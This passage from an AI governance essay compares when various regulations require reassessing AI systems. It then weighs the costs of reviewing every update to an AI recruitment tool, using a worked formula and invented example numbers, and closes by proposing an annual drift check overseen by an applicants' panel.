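| AI Act, fundamental rights assessment | Outdated information | The deployer, if the duty covers it | Optional |
| EU data protection assessment | A change in risk | The organisation using the data | Not explicitly required |
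| FDA change control plan | A significant change outside the approved plan | The manufacturer, under FDA supervision | Not required |
| US defence software instruction | A yearly deadline, if no review has come sooner | The calendar | Users only |
| HUDERIA | A scheduled review, or a change in the system or its context | The team using the method | Yes, to an extent the team chooses |

The mandatory rules mostly call for rechecking a system against requirements that somebody has already chosen. These checks would probably reveal a fall in accuracy, but if the tool works exactly as before, they could miss that applicants no longer accept the standard it meets.

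### The case against reviewing every update

Providers update AI systems constantly, often to correct faults. Schnurr argues that if "substantial modification" covered too much, companies would put off improvements to avoid another round of compliance work. CERRE, the think tank that published the paper, received support or input for the series from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have an interest in lighter rules. These members bear no responsibility for the paper's contents, and the argument is good regardless, because delaying improvements also harms applicants.

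A rough calculation shows how. Suppose an update would save $g$ people a week from wrongful rejection, and a full review would delay it by $w$ weeks. Let $q$ be the chance that the update contains a serious fault that the review would catch, and $h$ the number of people whom this fault would wrongly reject before anybody noticed. The review prevents more wrongful rejections than it causes if

$$q\,h > g\,w$$

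In an invented example, 30 people are wrongly rejected each week that a change is delayed, so an eight-week review causes 240 wrongful rejections. A serious fault in the change would cause 2,400, so the review prevents more wrongful rejections than it causes only if the chance of such a fault is above 10%. On average, it would prevent 48 for a small correction with a 2% chance of a serious fault and 600 for a new base model with a 25% chance.

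These numbers don't account for who is harmed. If the delay affects all applicants slightly but the fault would harm only people with disabilities, the provider might reasonably accept a longer delay than the formula gives. The provider could also shorten the review by reusing tests for the parts the update doesn't change, as the Blue Guide allows.

Panel members would also soon stop reading the papers if they were consulted about every update and had to discuss fifty minor corrections a year. Stopping updates altogether would be no better because, as Ferrario and Hatherley point out, the system would become less and less suited to the people it serves.

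Exempting small updates creates the opposite risk, that many of them will add up to a large change. Schnurr suggests that regulators could require a periodic check on whether a series of minor updates has become a substantial modification, though this would also add to companies' work. For the recruitment tool, the check could take little work. Once a year, the provider could run the current version and the one it first assessed on the same past applications. If the results differed by more than the applicants' panel had agreed to, the panel would meet to review the changed decisions.
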